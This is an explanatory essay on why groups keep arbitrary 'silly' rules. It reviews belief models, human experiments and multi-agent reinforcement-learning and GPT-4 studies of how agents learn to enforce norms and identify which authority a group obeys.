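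She can learn about water from scoldings over hats only if she assumes that villages that enforce their hat rule are more likely to protect their water. If the two were independent, she could watch a hundred scoldings and become certain that the village enforces its hat rule, but her belief that it protects its water would stay at 0.5. Suppose instead that 80% of villages that enforce the hat rule protect their water, and 20% of the other villages do. One scolding over a hat then raises her belief about water from 0.5 to 0.69, and a second raises it to 0.77, but further scoldings can never raise it above 0.8.

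In the simulations, punishers enforce every rule alike, so whether a bystander enforces the hat rule perfectly predicts whether they enforce the water rule. If the two were independent, members would learn nothing about important rules from meetings about silly ones, and a dense group would bear the burden of more signals without benefit, as the settled groups did. Members who wrongly assumed a connection would do even worse. For example, suppose 60% of bystanders enforced silly rules but only 40% enforced important ones. At density 0.9, where 90% of meetings involve silly rules, a member who counted all her meetings together would estimate the share of punishers at about 58% and stay in the group, even though staying left her worse off. Without the silly rules, she would have estimated 40% and left.

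### Does scolding over hats predict anything about water?

People seem to carry lessons over from one kind of breach to another. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to 17 breaches, such as swearing at a daycare. The participants then saw how other people had responded to 22 different breaches, and answered the original 17 again. Among those who had mostly seen others choose gossip, the predicted probability of choosing it themselves rose from 2.6% to 6.0%. Among those who had mostly seen others avoid or confront the offender, it rose by only about one percentage point.

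The effects were smaller for the other punishments, and confrontation rose only from 1.0% to 1.6% among participants who had mostly seen confrontation. Participants also only described what they would do, and more than nine in ten were women. The experiment suggests that observers generalize, as the worried farmer does, but we can't tell from it whether they are right to, because Désilets and colleagues chose which reactions each participant saw.

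*The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order* describes related evidence of a "cross-norm effect", in which people who see that a breach of one norm has not been dealt with become more likely to break another. Litter, for example, encourages theft as well as more litter. A popular explanation is that people expect to get away with it. The paper objects that this doesn't explain why litter should affect theft, and considers a different idea, that signs of disorder weaken people's general aim of behaving appropriately. The model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could explain the link between litter and theft, since someone who thinks the same bystanders police both would expect to get away with both. But if disorder simply makes people care less about norms, they may steal without concluding anything about bystanders.

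It is harder to find out whether groups that enforce one rule also enforce others. Comparisons between countries offer some evidence that they do. Researchers call a society *tight* if it has many strong norms and punishes deviation severely, and *loose* if it is permissive. According to *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, tighter countries have stricter constraints across everyday settings such as parks, libraries and workplaces, as well as more restrictive legal and religious institutions. A traveler who gets told off in a library might therefore expect strictness elsewhere in the country. But comparisons between countries don't show that the particular neighbors who complain about hats would also confront a thief.

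Bystanders who punish petty violations may not deter serious ones. In a field experiment, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, found that bystanders punished serious violations no more than slight ones, while their worry about retaliation grew with the seriousness of the violation. If bystanders punish both at the same rate, petty enforcement does predict serious enforcement, much as the model requires. But that rate may not deter someone who has far more to gain. A scolding would probably get people to wear hats but do very little to stop a farmer who can earn 3 more a week by stealing water.

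Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that people divide neatly into punishers and non-punishers. In *Choosy Moral Punishers*, Clavien, Tanner and colleagues (2012) told people that a talented young violinist had badly mistreated fellow students, and then let them vote in a music competition. Future teachers voted against her, but future police officers and high school students did not. Perhaps the teachers felt that the treatment of students was their business. If so, a newcomer can't assume that someone who polices one norm will police the others. Still, some people may resemble the model's non-punishers. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six economic games, and the most common strategy was never to punish.

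So the link between silly and important rules probably exists, but is much weaker than in the model. It should be strongest when the same people see both kinds of rule broken and punish the violations in the same way. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, took the model as a clear way to communicate an effect rather than an attempt to match reality closely, and that seems the right way to read its numbers.

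### Other explanations for arbitrary rules

Even if silly rules help people judge enforcement, that may not be why groups have them. The simulations show that silly rules can be useful under some conditions, but they don't show how a group would come to have them, because the simulated groups never add or drop rules.

Alternatively, such rules may mark membership. According to a lecture script from the Cultural Evolution Society, a visible norm can signal a larger set of norms that are harder to observe. Someone who wears the local hat has probably also learned how the village shares water, so it is safer to deal with her. In this account, people learn from who follows the rule, whereas in the legibility account they learn from how bystanders treat those who break it. The Awá case fits the marker account rather well, since the ethnographers read the odd man's arrows as a sign that he was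 becoming less Awá. In *silly online rules*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader commented that "the sillier the better" for telling groups apart, presumably because outsiders are unlikely to adopt a silly practice by accident.

Eric Posner, a legal scholar, has proposed that people keep norms to show that they are patient. *Law, Selfishness, and Signals* (2015) explains that patient people make reliable long-term partners because they care about the future. The signal works only if the rule is burdensome enough to put impatient people off. The legibility account needs silly rules to impose little burden, so the two accounts make opposite predictions about how burdensome these rules should be. The hours that Awá men spend on their arrows look more like Posner's signals, although some of that work produces usable arrows. The burden of keeping a rule has no clear place in the simulations, where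 the scofflaws who keep or break the rules don't belong to the group. Members spend effort only on showing that they would punish, and mocking a man for his feathers takes very little.

Silly rules might also be a by-product of how people pass on knowledge. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) describe the view that people depend on customs whose purpose they can't see, such as avoiding certain plants, and keep the useless ones along with the useful because they can't tell them apart. Children even copy steps in an adult's routine that plainly do nothing, and treat them as obligatory.

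Köster and colleagues argue that neither the marker account nor the by-product account explains why silly rules are so widespread, since a society would do better with fewer rules that bring no material benefit. This is a fair objection to the marker account, because a few markers should be enough to tell who belongs. It is a weaker objection to the by-product account, because people can't discard useless rules if they don't know which ones are useless. Köster and colleagues suggest instead that silly rules give people practice at enforcing rules, and they tested this idea with learning agents.

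All of these could be true of the same hat, and there is little evidence to separate them. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader asked for evidence that silly rules help groups at all. The post's author pointed to the simulations, conceded that they can't show what goes on in people's heads, and suggested comparing how long Slack groups survive with heavy or light use of emoticons. But friendly, busy groups probably use more emoticons and also last longer for other reasons. A better test would be to look at what happens after a group's confidence is shaken, since according to the legibility account, silly rules are worth having only then.

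### Machines that ignore the hat rule

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect an AI system that can't tell silly rules from important ones to make two mistakes. First, it would expect both kinds of rule to vary equally from place to place, so it would be too confident that the next town has the same dress code and not confident enough that the town restricts speeding. Second, it would treat every rule it saw people enforce as equally valuable to them. That does no harm while it can keep every rule, but in an emergency it might give up some safety to preserve etiquette, when it would do better to drop the etiquette. If the legibility account is right, dropping the etiquette also does a little harm, unless onlookers can see that there is an emergency.

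They also ask what would happen if many machines joined a human group but didn't help enforce its silly rules, and whether this would have the same effect as having fewer such rules. In the Washington Post commentary *We're going to live in a world of bots*, Hadfield (2018) warned against treating these rules as "window-dressing". The answer seems to depend on how people interpret a machine's silence. If they ignore it, they lose some observations, much as they would with fewer silly rules. But if they count the machine as another neighbor who saw a bare head and didn't care, they would lower their estimate of how much the village enforces its rules. With the numbers from the illustration, a single silent robot could lower a newcomer's belief from 0.5 to 0.11, even in a village where every human neighbor would have objected.

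A robot programmed to scold anyone with a bare head would create the opposite problem, because it would scold just as reliably even if the villagers had stopped enforcing any rules. A newcomer who mistook it for an ordinary neighbor would think her water was safer than it is.

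## What do learning agents gain from pointless rules and visible institutions?

Punishing someone for breaking a rule takes some skill. A villager who scolds a neighbor for going bareheaded has to notice the bare head, catch up with the neighbor and make clear what she objects to. If she scolds the wrong person, she makes an enemy for nothing. In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, punishers had this skill from the start, and silly rules only showed the other members how many punishers there were. Other researchers have studied agents that must first learn how to punish and what to avoid.

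These agents use *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error in which a program receives a number, its reward, after each action. Training makes the program more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. None of these agents contains a language model. They start by moving at random and need many millions of steps to become competent. Researchers later tested language models in similar worlds.

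### A poison that acts too late

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, built a small world full of berries in 24 colors. Eight agents at a time move through it, each seeing only its own surroundings and earning 4 points for every berry it eats. Berries grow back so quickly that the agents hardly compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous. The poison takes effect after 100 steps, and from then on the agent earns only 1 point per berry.

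An agent that eats a berry every five steps will have eaten about 20 others by the time a pink berry starts to do harm, and nothing shows which berry was responsible. Researchers call this a *credit assignment* problem, and the agents could not solve it alone. In groups without any rules, the time they spent poisoned never fell.

Punishment can come much sooner than the effects of the poison. Any agent can fire a beam at a neighbor, losing 20 points itself and taking 35 from the neighbor. In groups with rules, an agent that eats a forbidden berry changes color, which every other agent can see but it can't. Anyone who hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark then disappears. An agent that eats a pink berry near one that has learned to punish may therefore lose 35 points within a few steps, soon enough to have a far better chance of connecting the loss with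 the berry.

Köster and colleagues compared groups with no rules, groups that banned only the pink berry, and groups that banned the pink berry and one harmless color. Both bans produced the same mark and the same payoffs, so the important rule differed from the silly one only because the pink berry was poisonous. For each version with rules, they trained 15 separate populations of 12 agents, and the software drew eight of the 12 for each 1,000-step episode.

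Somebody has to learn to punish before punishment can teach anyone anything, and this is harder than it sounds. If a share p of an agent's targets carry a mark, firing without looking brings it an average of

15p − 20(1 − p) = 35p − 20,

which is positive only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. An agent that can't yet tell marked neighbors from unmarked ones usually does best to stop firing altogether. To learn the exception, it has to hit marked neighbors often enough to discover that this pays. A second forbidden color puts more of them in its way. If all colors are equally common and the agents eat whatever they come across, one berry in 12 now produces a mark, compared with one in 24 before.

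The groups' behavior fit this explanation. Agents first stopped firing at unmarked neighbors, then fired at marked ones more and more often, and only after that began to eat fewer forbidden berries. In the groups with the silly rule, agents at first ate more forbidden berries, since there were twice as many kinds, and they also punished more. Later they spent less time poisoned than agents in the groups with only the important rule, and they ate fewer forbidden berries in total despite having more kinds to avoid.

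The extra rule has drawbacks. When an agent punishes an offender, the offender loses 35 points and the punisher gains 15, so the group loses 20, the value of five berries. When an agent shoots an unmarked neighbor, the group loses 55. Agents that obey the silly rule also pass up good food, though they probably lose little because there are 22 other harmless colors.

To see whether the silly rule helped overall, Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods of 100 million steps and compared the groups' rewards after subtracting all losses from punishment. Groups with the silly rule got significantly more reward in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correcting for ten comparisons. They had no significant advantage in the other seven periods. The silly rule seems to have helped the groups learn faster without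 permanently increasing their reward. Silly rules were of similarly limited use in the belief model.

Early punishment is also linked to later health within each kind of group. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. Under the silly rule the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance with 15 populations. All of those populations punished a lot early on, so there was less variation to compare.

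Correlations among agents that constantly react to one another are hard to interpret, so the researchers also tested agents alone. They copied each agent at 20 points in its training and put the copy, which could no longer learn, in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. They then timed how long the copy took to eat the berry or fire at the agent. Copies from the groups with the silly rule fired sooner at the marked agent and were better at leaving the pink berry alone. Agents in those groups had evidently learned more, and weren't behaving well just because skilled punishers surrounded them.

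As with the extra meetings in the belief model, the benefit presumably comes from having more occasions to learn, not from the rule being silly. It's unclear how far the practice would carry over outside the simulation. Köster and colleagues argue that people can transfer the skill of enforcement from one rule to another, because chasing an offender is much the same whatever the offense, but must learn to comply with each rule separately. Transfer is perfect in the simulation because the same mark stands for both offenses and a punisher never has to see or judge the act. A villager who has become good at spotting bare heads still has to learn what stealing water looks like. She may have learned how to confront people, but the benefit is probably smaller than it was for the simulated agents.

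The mark acts as a classification institution that never makes a mistake and that everyone automatically obeys when punishing. Köster and colleagues also supplied the motive to punish by rewarding each correct shot with 15 points, almost as much as four berries. They acknowledge that this does not explain where a taste for punishing comes from.

### A rule that nobody wrote

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) simulate a world with no preset rules and let the agents form their own. An act becomes an offense only if the group has punished similar acts before.

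Their main game has 16 agents and 384 places where red, green or blue berries grow. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and the other half get 2 for a green one, and any other berry is worth 1. Agents can replant a berry in a different color, which takes time and earns nothing. At each step, a place produces a ripe berry with a probability of 0.0000025 times the number of berries of its color. The whole field therefore yields about 0.12 berries per step when the three colors are equally common, and about 0.37 when all the berries are the same color.

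The agents would therefore do much better if they settled on one color. Even an all-blue field, which is nobody's first choice, would yield 0.37 points per step, compared with at most 0.2 from an even mix. But the agents have different favorites, and each would rather eat than plant.

An agent takes on the color it last planted and may turn gray when it eats, so a gray agent is probably leaving the planting to others. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child with chocolate on its face after stealing a cookie. Here too, agents can fire a beam at each other, and an agent hit twice in quick succession loses 10 points. Some of the firing is unrelated to norms, since an agent can also use the beam to drive a rival away from a ripe berry.

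The researchers made all sanctions public. Whenever one agent is within range of another, every agent receives a record of what the first one saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval. For human drivers, the equivalent would be a shared database of dashcam footage showing every moment when someone could have honked and whether they did.

Each agent privately trains a classifier on this record. Given what a possible punisher sees, the classifier outputs a number Ψ (psi) between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the group is to fire. Whenever the agent fires, it then receives an additional reward of

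+α if Ψ ≥ 0.5, or −β if Ψ < 0.5.

In the berry game, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4. An agent that does not punish gets neither, so it loses nothing directly by leaving punishment to others.

This additional reward can turn an accident into a norm. Suppose that early in training, gray agents and colored agents each come within range 1,000 times, and others happen to fire at gray ones 30 times and at colored ones 20 times. Both rates are so low that a classifier trained on the raw record would predict no firing in either case. But Vinitsky and colleagues give the few cases of firing as much total weight as the many cases of holding fire. Gray agents were the ones in range in 60% of the cases of firing and about 50% of the cases of holding fire, so their Ψ is about 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 0.55. For colored agents it is about 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 0.44.

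Firing at a gray agent now brings a bonus, and firing at a colored one brings a penalty. This makes the next batch of records more lopsided, and the imbalance grows until agents that eat without planting can expect to be punished. In effect, each classifier rewards punishing whatever the group already punishes more than average, which the researchers call a bandwagon effect. If the chance imbalance had gone the other way, the group might have begun to punish planters.

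Over 20 training runs, the groups with classifiers grew on average more than half of their berries in one color, and they earned more than groups without classifiers, even after losses from being hit. Classifiers also helped in ten runs of a second game, in which apples grow only if agents agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The number of shots stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from choosing better targets.

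The norms that emerged weren't always good. Some groups settled on blue because they happened to plant a lot of it early on and then punished anyone who planted anything else. Vinitsky and colleagues see this as realistic, since human norms can be just as arbitrary, but they acknowledge that in some games their agents might arrive only at harmful or very unfair norms. They also don't fully explain how a group selects one stable pattern over another. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) addresses the more general question of how norms can emerge through correlated equilibria.

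The agents responded to the visible sign of an offense as well as to the offense itself. In an early version of the berry game, agents in a field of a single color had little left to replant, so they stayed gray after eating and looked like free riders. They learned to keep recoloring berries just to avoid staying gray. The researchers then changed the game so that agents rarely turn gray once one color dominates.

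To test what happens when agents see few sanctions, Vinitsky and colleagues trained each classifier in the cleaning game only on the sanctions that its own agent had observed. These groups still earned more than groups without classifiers, but less than groups with the full public record. Each agent had far fewer examples to learn from, which probably made its idea of the norm less accurate.

Sanctions can also become rare because a norm succeeds. The researchers normally stopped training the classifiers after a fixed time, which was 50 million steps in the cleaning game. When they kept training them, the groups' earnings rose sharply and then collapsed. One possible reason is that once an offense disappears, the classifiers get no new examples of it and stop classifying it as an offense. Another is that agents still fire at cooperative neighbors by accident while offenders are becoming scarce,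 so the classifiers learn to recommend punishing cooperation. The researchers couldn't determine which explanation was right.

A village could run into the first problem if nobody had watered at night for years. Scolding each other over hats would keep the neighbors in practice, but it wouldn't remind them that night watering is forbidden. Stopping the classifiers early preserves the norm but also makes it permanent. Vinitsky and colleagues hope that records of sanctions will one day let self-driving cars adapt to the customs of each city. A car whose classifier had stopped learning would keep applying the old city's customs in a new one.

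### An altar in the berry field

A notice at the well would remind the neighbors of the rule even if nobody had broken it for years, and someone could change the notice overnight. *Altared Environments* (Trivedi et al., 2024) adds something similar to the berry game, an "altar" of three by three squares in the middle of the map that displays the color the group is supposed to plant. The name refers to the idea that people once built sacred places to represent authoritative sources of rules.

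Each agent has a memory slot that starts empty. When the agent steps onto the altar, the software copies the displayed color into the slot, and from then on the color is part of what the agent observes. The agent has to learn that it loses points by firing at neighbors of that color and gains points by firing at anyone else.

Trivedi and colleagues trained groups of 16 agents, half of which preferred red berries and half green. A hit always cost the target 10 points, but the effect on the shooter varied:

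| Condition | Shooter's payoff | What the agents can look up |
|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | 0, whoever the target is | Nothing |
| Hidden rule | −10 for hitting a red agent, +10 for hitting any other | Nothing |
| Altar | The same as under the hidden rule | The color red, after a visit to the altar |

The researchers expected agents to learn first how the altar related to the rewards for firing, then how to punish correctly, and finally how to avoid punishment by planting red. They compared the groups by points from berries minus losses from being hit. They left out what shooters gained or lost by firing because including it would have inflated the scores of groups that fired a lot.

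The groups with an altar scored highest throughout training, followed by those with the hidden rule and then those with free sanctioning, which never agreed on a color. By the end, the fields of the altar and hidden-rule groups differed little, and in both more than 95% of the berries were the same color halfway through an episode. But the altar groups reached that level sooner and had fewer members that planted other colors or didn't plant at all.

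The two kinds of group differed more in how they punished. Both learned to avoid hitting red agents, but correct sanctions became more frequent during training in the groups with the altar, while the groups with the hidden rule largely stopped sanctioning. The payoffs may explain why an agent would stop. If a share s of its neighbors are red, firing without looking earns it an average of 10(1 − 2s) points, which is positive only while fewer than half of them are red. Once most neighbors comply, an agent gains points from firing only if it checks the target's color first. The agents in the altar groups apparently learned to do this more reliably. Some of their later sanctions may have been rather pointless, however, because a gray agent in an almost entirely red field has hardly anything left to replant.

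The altar's apparent effect is harder to explain. It displayed red throughout training, so it gave agents no information they couldn't learn from the rewards. An agent that has learned to fire at everyone who isn't red doesn't need to consult it. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the altar helped agents connect the rule with the rewards for correct punishment. That is possible, since an extra input can make a pattern easier for a neural network to learn, but the groups may also have differed by chance. The researchers don't report a statistical test or how many times they repeated the training.

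A better test would be to have the altar display red, green or blue at random in each new episode. An agent that had memorized one color would be right a third of the time, while an agent that could read the altar would know the rule after a single visit. Trivedi and colleagues propose such experiments as future work, and predict that agents that have learned to use an altar will adapt quickly to places with different rules. Their results don't show this, because the agents never encountered a second rule.

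### From one fixed rule to an unfamiliar one

The three kinds of agent have quite different evidence about what their group punishes, and different reasons to join in.

| | Source of the rule | Evidence available to an agent | Reason to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | The researchers, who keep it hidden | Marks on offenders, and its own rewards and losses | 15 points for hitting a marked agent, and a loss of 20 for hitting any other |
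| Vinitsky and colleagues | The agents' own early sanctions | A public record of who fired at whom, and what they saw | A small bonus for agreeing with its classifier, and a larger penalty for disagreeing |
| Trivedi and colleagues | The researchers, who display it on the altar | The color on the altar, and its own rewards and losses | 10 points for a correct hit, and a loss of 10 for an incorrect one |

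Only the altar experiment is relevant to recognizing an institution, because only its agents can consult a source of the rule that is separate from the punishments. The agents in the other two studies learn about the rule from its enforcement. That can be enough if the group's rule never changes, but it puts them at a disadvantage when the rule does change.

For example, suppose the ban in the first berry world moved from pink to orange. Agents there would still punish correctly, because they respond to marks, whichever berry produced them. But each agent would have to learn to avoid orange by being punished. So they have learned to enforce rules in general but to comply only with specific ones. The agents that rely on classifiers would be worse off, because after the cutoff they would still punish by the old norm.

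Even an altar that changed color would be an easy case, because there is only one altar and the rewards always agree with it. The newcomer to the village with two chieftains can't rely on that. To test whether a learning agent can recognize authority, researchers would need to add a second altar showing a different color that nobody enforces. An agent that had learned only to obey altars would then have no way to choose between them.

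Later researchers have given language models very different amounts of help in learning a group's rules. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents compete for rewards and read the norms in their prompts. They can report each other, and in the simplest version a report always removes the accused agent, which then earns nothing more. The agents have to decide whether to obey and whom to report, but they don't have to work out the rules.

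Li and colleagues hide the norm from their agents. They train a conventional reinforcement-learning agent from scratch on each norm for a million steps. A language-model newcomer gets only 200 steps to work out the norm and must then follow it in new situations without further feedback. The best model completed its task without breaking the norm in 55.3% of test episodes. Models sometimes changed their behavior after being sanctioned, but they learned little from seeing other agents sanctioned. The classifiers of Vinitsky and colleagues had learned mainly from public sanctions of this kind.

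## How can a language-model agent find the institution a group obeys?

The altar was the only institution in the berry field. Sarkar and colleagues instead put a newcomer that runs on GPT-4 into a village they named Skymeadow, where several chieftains may issue orders and the neighbors enforce the orders of at most one. The neighbors follow scripts, so only the newcomer has anything to learn.

In some other designs, the agents make up the rules. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) describes one such architecture, CRSEC, in which agents called "norm entrepreneurs" start with personal norms and try to get others to adopt them. The newcomer in Skymeadow instead has to find an authority that already exists.

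### Two questions before each harvest

The normative module is a layer of software around GPT-4. GPT-4 doesn't change during the experiment, so whatever the newcomer learns must be stored either in its memory, a written record of what it has seen, or in a short list of numbers, one for each chieftain.

In each round, the chieftains make announcements, the villagers discuss them, and everyone harvests. GPT-4 proposes candidate actions, such as picking plums, based on the software's description of events and its list of crops.

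The module then prompts GPT-4 to predict, for each candidate, whether the community will criticize it and whether each institution, meaning each chieftain, will criticize it. Predicting a chieftain's reaction is easy, since a chieftain who has just called for apples presumably disapproves of plums. Predicting the community's reaction is harder, because the only evidence is how the neighbors have treated people so far.

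If the neighbors tend to criticize what Ophilia would criticize, she is a good guide to what they punish, so her number, called her *weight*, rises relative to the other chieftains' weights. Finally, the newcomer chooses the candidate that seems likely to bring it the least criticism, relying most on the chieftain with the largest weight. The newcomer can also criticize its neighbors.

Sarkar and colleagues don't fully explain how the newcomer learns the weights. They write that it learns them from the answers to the two questions, but both answers are GPT-4's own predictions. If the module compares one prediction with the other, a wrong prediction that the neighbors will defend Ophilia will raise her weight and reinforce the mistake. It would be safer to compare each chieftain's orders with the criticism that actually occurs, as the worked example below does.

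They also argue that once the right chieftain has the largest weight, their condition for a correlated equilibrium holds. This doesn't follow, because the condition requires that no one can gain by punishing differently from everyone else. That depends on how the neighbors behave, and the newcomer's opinion of the chieftains can't make it true.

### Halving the weight of a poor guide

The module updates the weights with the *Weighted Majority Algorithm*, which the computer scientists Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. The algorithm combines advice from several sources when you don't know which to trust. Every source starts with a weight of 1. Before each decision, you add up the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total. Afterwards, you multiply the weight of every source that was wrong by a fixed fraction. Sarkar and colleagues don't specify the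 fraction, but one half is a common choice.

Suppose there are three chieftains, Ophilia, Bram and Cora, and the neighbors obey Ophilia. Each chieftain announces a fruit, which amounts to predicting that the neighbors will criticize anyone who picks a different one.

| Morning | Ophilia | Bram | Cora | Newcomer picks | Do the neighbors criticize it? | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
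| 1 | apples | apples | plums | apples | No | 1, 1, 1/2 |
| 2 | peaches | plums | plums | plums | Yes | 1, 1/2, 1/4 |
| 3 | bananas | bananas | oranges | bananas | No | 1, 1/2, 1/8 |
| 4 | apples | oranges | oranges | apples | No | 1, 1/4, 1/16 |

On the second morning, Bram and Cora outweigh Ophilia by 1.5 to 1, so the newcomer follows them and makes its only mistake. On the fourth morning they both disagree with her again, but their combined weight is now only 5/8 to her 1, so the newcomer follows her and picks apples. After four mornings, Ophilia has made no errors, Bram two and Cora four. Ophilia's share of the total weight is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/16), or about 76%.

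When a chieftain makes a mistake, the newcomer halves that chieftain's weight instead of ignoring the chieftain from then on, because neighbors sometimes miss violations. If nobody sees the newcomer pick the wrong fruit, it won't get the scolding that Ophilia's announcement predicted. Her weight can recover afterward, whereas dropping her would leave the newcomer without its best guide.

A newcomer can usually rule out more chieftains when nobody scolds it than when somebody does. Suppose five chieftains each name a different crop and the newcomer picks plums. If the neighbors scold it, it can rule out only the chieftain who called for plums. If nobody scolds it, it can rule out the other four, provided that somebody was watching.

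Littlestone and Warmuth also proved a limit on how many wrong decisions the method can lead to. For halving, the proof is short. Let n be the number of chieftains, m the number of errors the best of them makes, and M the number of wrong decisions by the newcomer. The total weight starts at n. The newcomer goes wrong only when at least half of the total weight is on the wrong side, and that weight is then cut in half, so the total falls to at most three-quarters of what it was. After M wrong decisions it is at most n(3/4)^M. The best chieftain's own weight is (1/2)^m, which can't be larger than the total, so

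(1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M, which means that M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

With three chieftains, one of whom is never wrong, the newcomer makes at most three wrong decisions, however the others behave. With a thousand chieftains the limit is still only 24, so the number of people who claim authority matters less than whether any of them is reliable. If even Ophilia's announcements are wrong on 10 mornings out of 100, the newcomer with three chieftains could go wrong on as many as 27. These limits assume that the newcomer always follows the side with more total weight, so they aren't guaranteed if GPT-4 can overrule the weights.

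### Rejecting the only chieftain

If Ophilia is the only chieftain and the neighbors ignore her, the algorithm doesn't help, because the weighted majority of a single source is whatever that source recommends. After four errors Ophilia's weight is down to 1/16, but this is still 100% of the total, so the newcomer would go on obeying her forever. The limit on wrong decisions doesn't help either, because the best chieftain is wrong every morning.

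Sarkar and colleagues don't explain how the module escapes this, but their description allows at least two ways. One is to scale Ophilia's disapproval by her weight. For example, the penalty for picking a fruit could be the chance that the neighbors criticize it, plus Ophilia's weight w if she would disapprove. If GPT-4 estimates a 50% chance that the neighbors criticize apples and a 10% chance that they criticize bananas, the penalty is 0.5 for apples and 0.1 + w for bananas. Apples have the lower penalty when w is 1 or 1/2. After Ophilia's second error, w drops to 1/4, the penalty for bananas drops to 0.35, and the newcomer stops obeying her.

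The newcomer still has to choose among the other crops. A critic may name the right one. In a sample reprimand from Sarkar and colleagues, the critic tells a villager who picked apples that everyone is supposed to harvest berries. If no critic names the crop, the newcomer has to look at what the neighbors pick.

The other solution is to add an alternative to Ophilia, such as the assumption that the neighbors will criticize anyone who doesn't pick what most of them picked last time. The algorithm can then compare the two sources, and it soon favors the alternative. But this teaches a newcomer to go along with the majority. That is sensible in a village whose only chieftain has no followers, and Sarkar and colleagues describe the aim of this experiment as aligning with the other agents.

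### What the newcomers picked

Sarkar and colleagues' environment, *Normative Orchards*, has five crops: apples, bananas, peaches, oranges and plums. On arrival, the newcomer was told only to be a good citizen. They compared a newcomer that had the module with a baseline, the same kind of agent without it. They ran each setting three times and scored the newcomer's picks once its behavior had settled, which took four to eight rounds.

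| | One chieftain, whom the neighbors ignore | Several chieftains, one of whom the neighbors obey |
|---|---|---|
| What the neighbors do | All pick a different crop from the one she names, and criticize anyone who follows her | All pick the crop that the same chieftain names, and criticize anyone who doesn't |
| What the researchers varied | The number of crops and of neighbors | The number of chieftains and of neighbors |
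| Newcomer with the module | Wrongly picks her crop when there is one neighbor, but almost never when there are five | Picks the right crop at least 90% of the time in every setting |
| Baseline | Keeps picking a high proportion of her crop | Often fails to settle on the right crop, especially when there are few neighbors |

The module clearly changed how GPT-4 behaved. Three runs per setting is very few, since an agent that succeeds 37% of the time would succeed in all three about one time in 20. But the module's advantage appeared in both experiments and across many combinations of crops, chieftains and neighbors, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

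The module fails when the newcomer has only one neighbor. Sarkar and colleagues defend this as reasonable because the community then has only three members, the newcomer, the chieftain and the neighbor, so following the consensus could mean following the chieftain. This defense counts the chieftain's announcement as a vote, but in Hadfield and Weingast's theory an announcement matters only if people punish others for violating it. Here only the neighbor punishes, by criticizing the newcomer for obeying the chieftain, so a newcomer that attended only to sanctions should have sided with the neighbor.

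It may have needed more evidence, since a single neighbor can deliver only one scolding per round, compared with five from five neighbors. But if each scolding halved the chieftain's weight, four would have cut it to 1/16, and the researchers waited at least four rounds. Either the module lowers weights more slowly, or GPT-4 relies on the chieftain more than the weights would suggest. The error also grew with the number of crops, perhaps because a newcomer that doubts the chieftain has more alternatives to sort through.

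The baseline may obey the ignored chieftain, Ophilia, partly because of its instructions. She addresses the villagers as "valued citizens" and says that apples are important to the community's prosperity. Since the baseline is told only to be a good citizen, it could reasonably take this as a reason to obey her. It might have done much better if it had been told to avoid annoying the neighbors.

The baseline also did worse in the second experiment when it had what Sarkar and colleagues call "more restricted options", which is more puzzling because chance alone should favor an agent with fewer crops or chieftains to choose from. Sarkar and colleagues also write that the module identifies the authority more rapidly, but the score was taken after behavior had settled, so it measures how well the newcomer ended up, not how fast it got there.

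The one run that Sarkar and colleagues print at length makes it hard to tell what the newcomers could learn from criticism. In each of eight half-hour rounds, Ophilia calls for apples. Four villagers, Alice, John, Anthony and Jane, object that the elders taught them to diversify, but then pick bananas 30 times out of 32. After a round in which nobody picked an apple, Alice complains that many people are rushing to harvest them. When Anthony picks apples twice in a row, nobody criticizes him by name.

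A newcomer could gather from this talk that the village disapproves of apples. But the newcomer couldn't learn this by matching scoldings to acts, as the weights require, because the villagers complain whether or not anyone has picked an apple. The villagers cite the elders' teaching in every round, but the elders aren't on the list of institutions that make announcements. If the elders are the real authority in this village, the module has no announcement of theirs to compare with the neighbors' reactions.

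### Would copying the neighbors work as well?

In both experiments, all the neighbors pick the same crop. A newcomer could ignore every chieftain, copy what most of the neighbors picked last time, and be right from the second round on, as long as the crop stayed the same. In the village with one neighbor, this strategy would even have beaten the module, because it needs only one neighbor to copy.

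In their second experiment, Sarkar and colleagues score the newcomer by how many apples it picks, and the chieftain the group obeys calls for apples. If she always does, the score can't distinguish a newcomer that recognizes her authority from one that copies the majority or one that has noticed that nobody complains about apples. The chieftains make an announcement in every round, so Sarkar and colleagues could easily have varied the orders.

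Language models may not copy as readily as this objection suggests. The baseline could copy the same neighbors but often failed to. The newer models that Li and colleagues tested learned mainly from their own violations and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed it had to keep more than six squares away from members of other social groups. It saw other agents come closer 173 times without penalty, but gave up the belief only after it was penalized for one of its own moves. By contrast, most people who played the same game said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own violations.

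So GPT-4 may have learned more from scoldings in Skymeadow than from what its neighbors picked. That still wouldn't show that it had recognized an authority, since it may have learned only that apples are safe.

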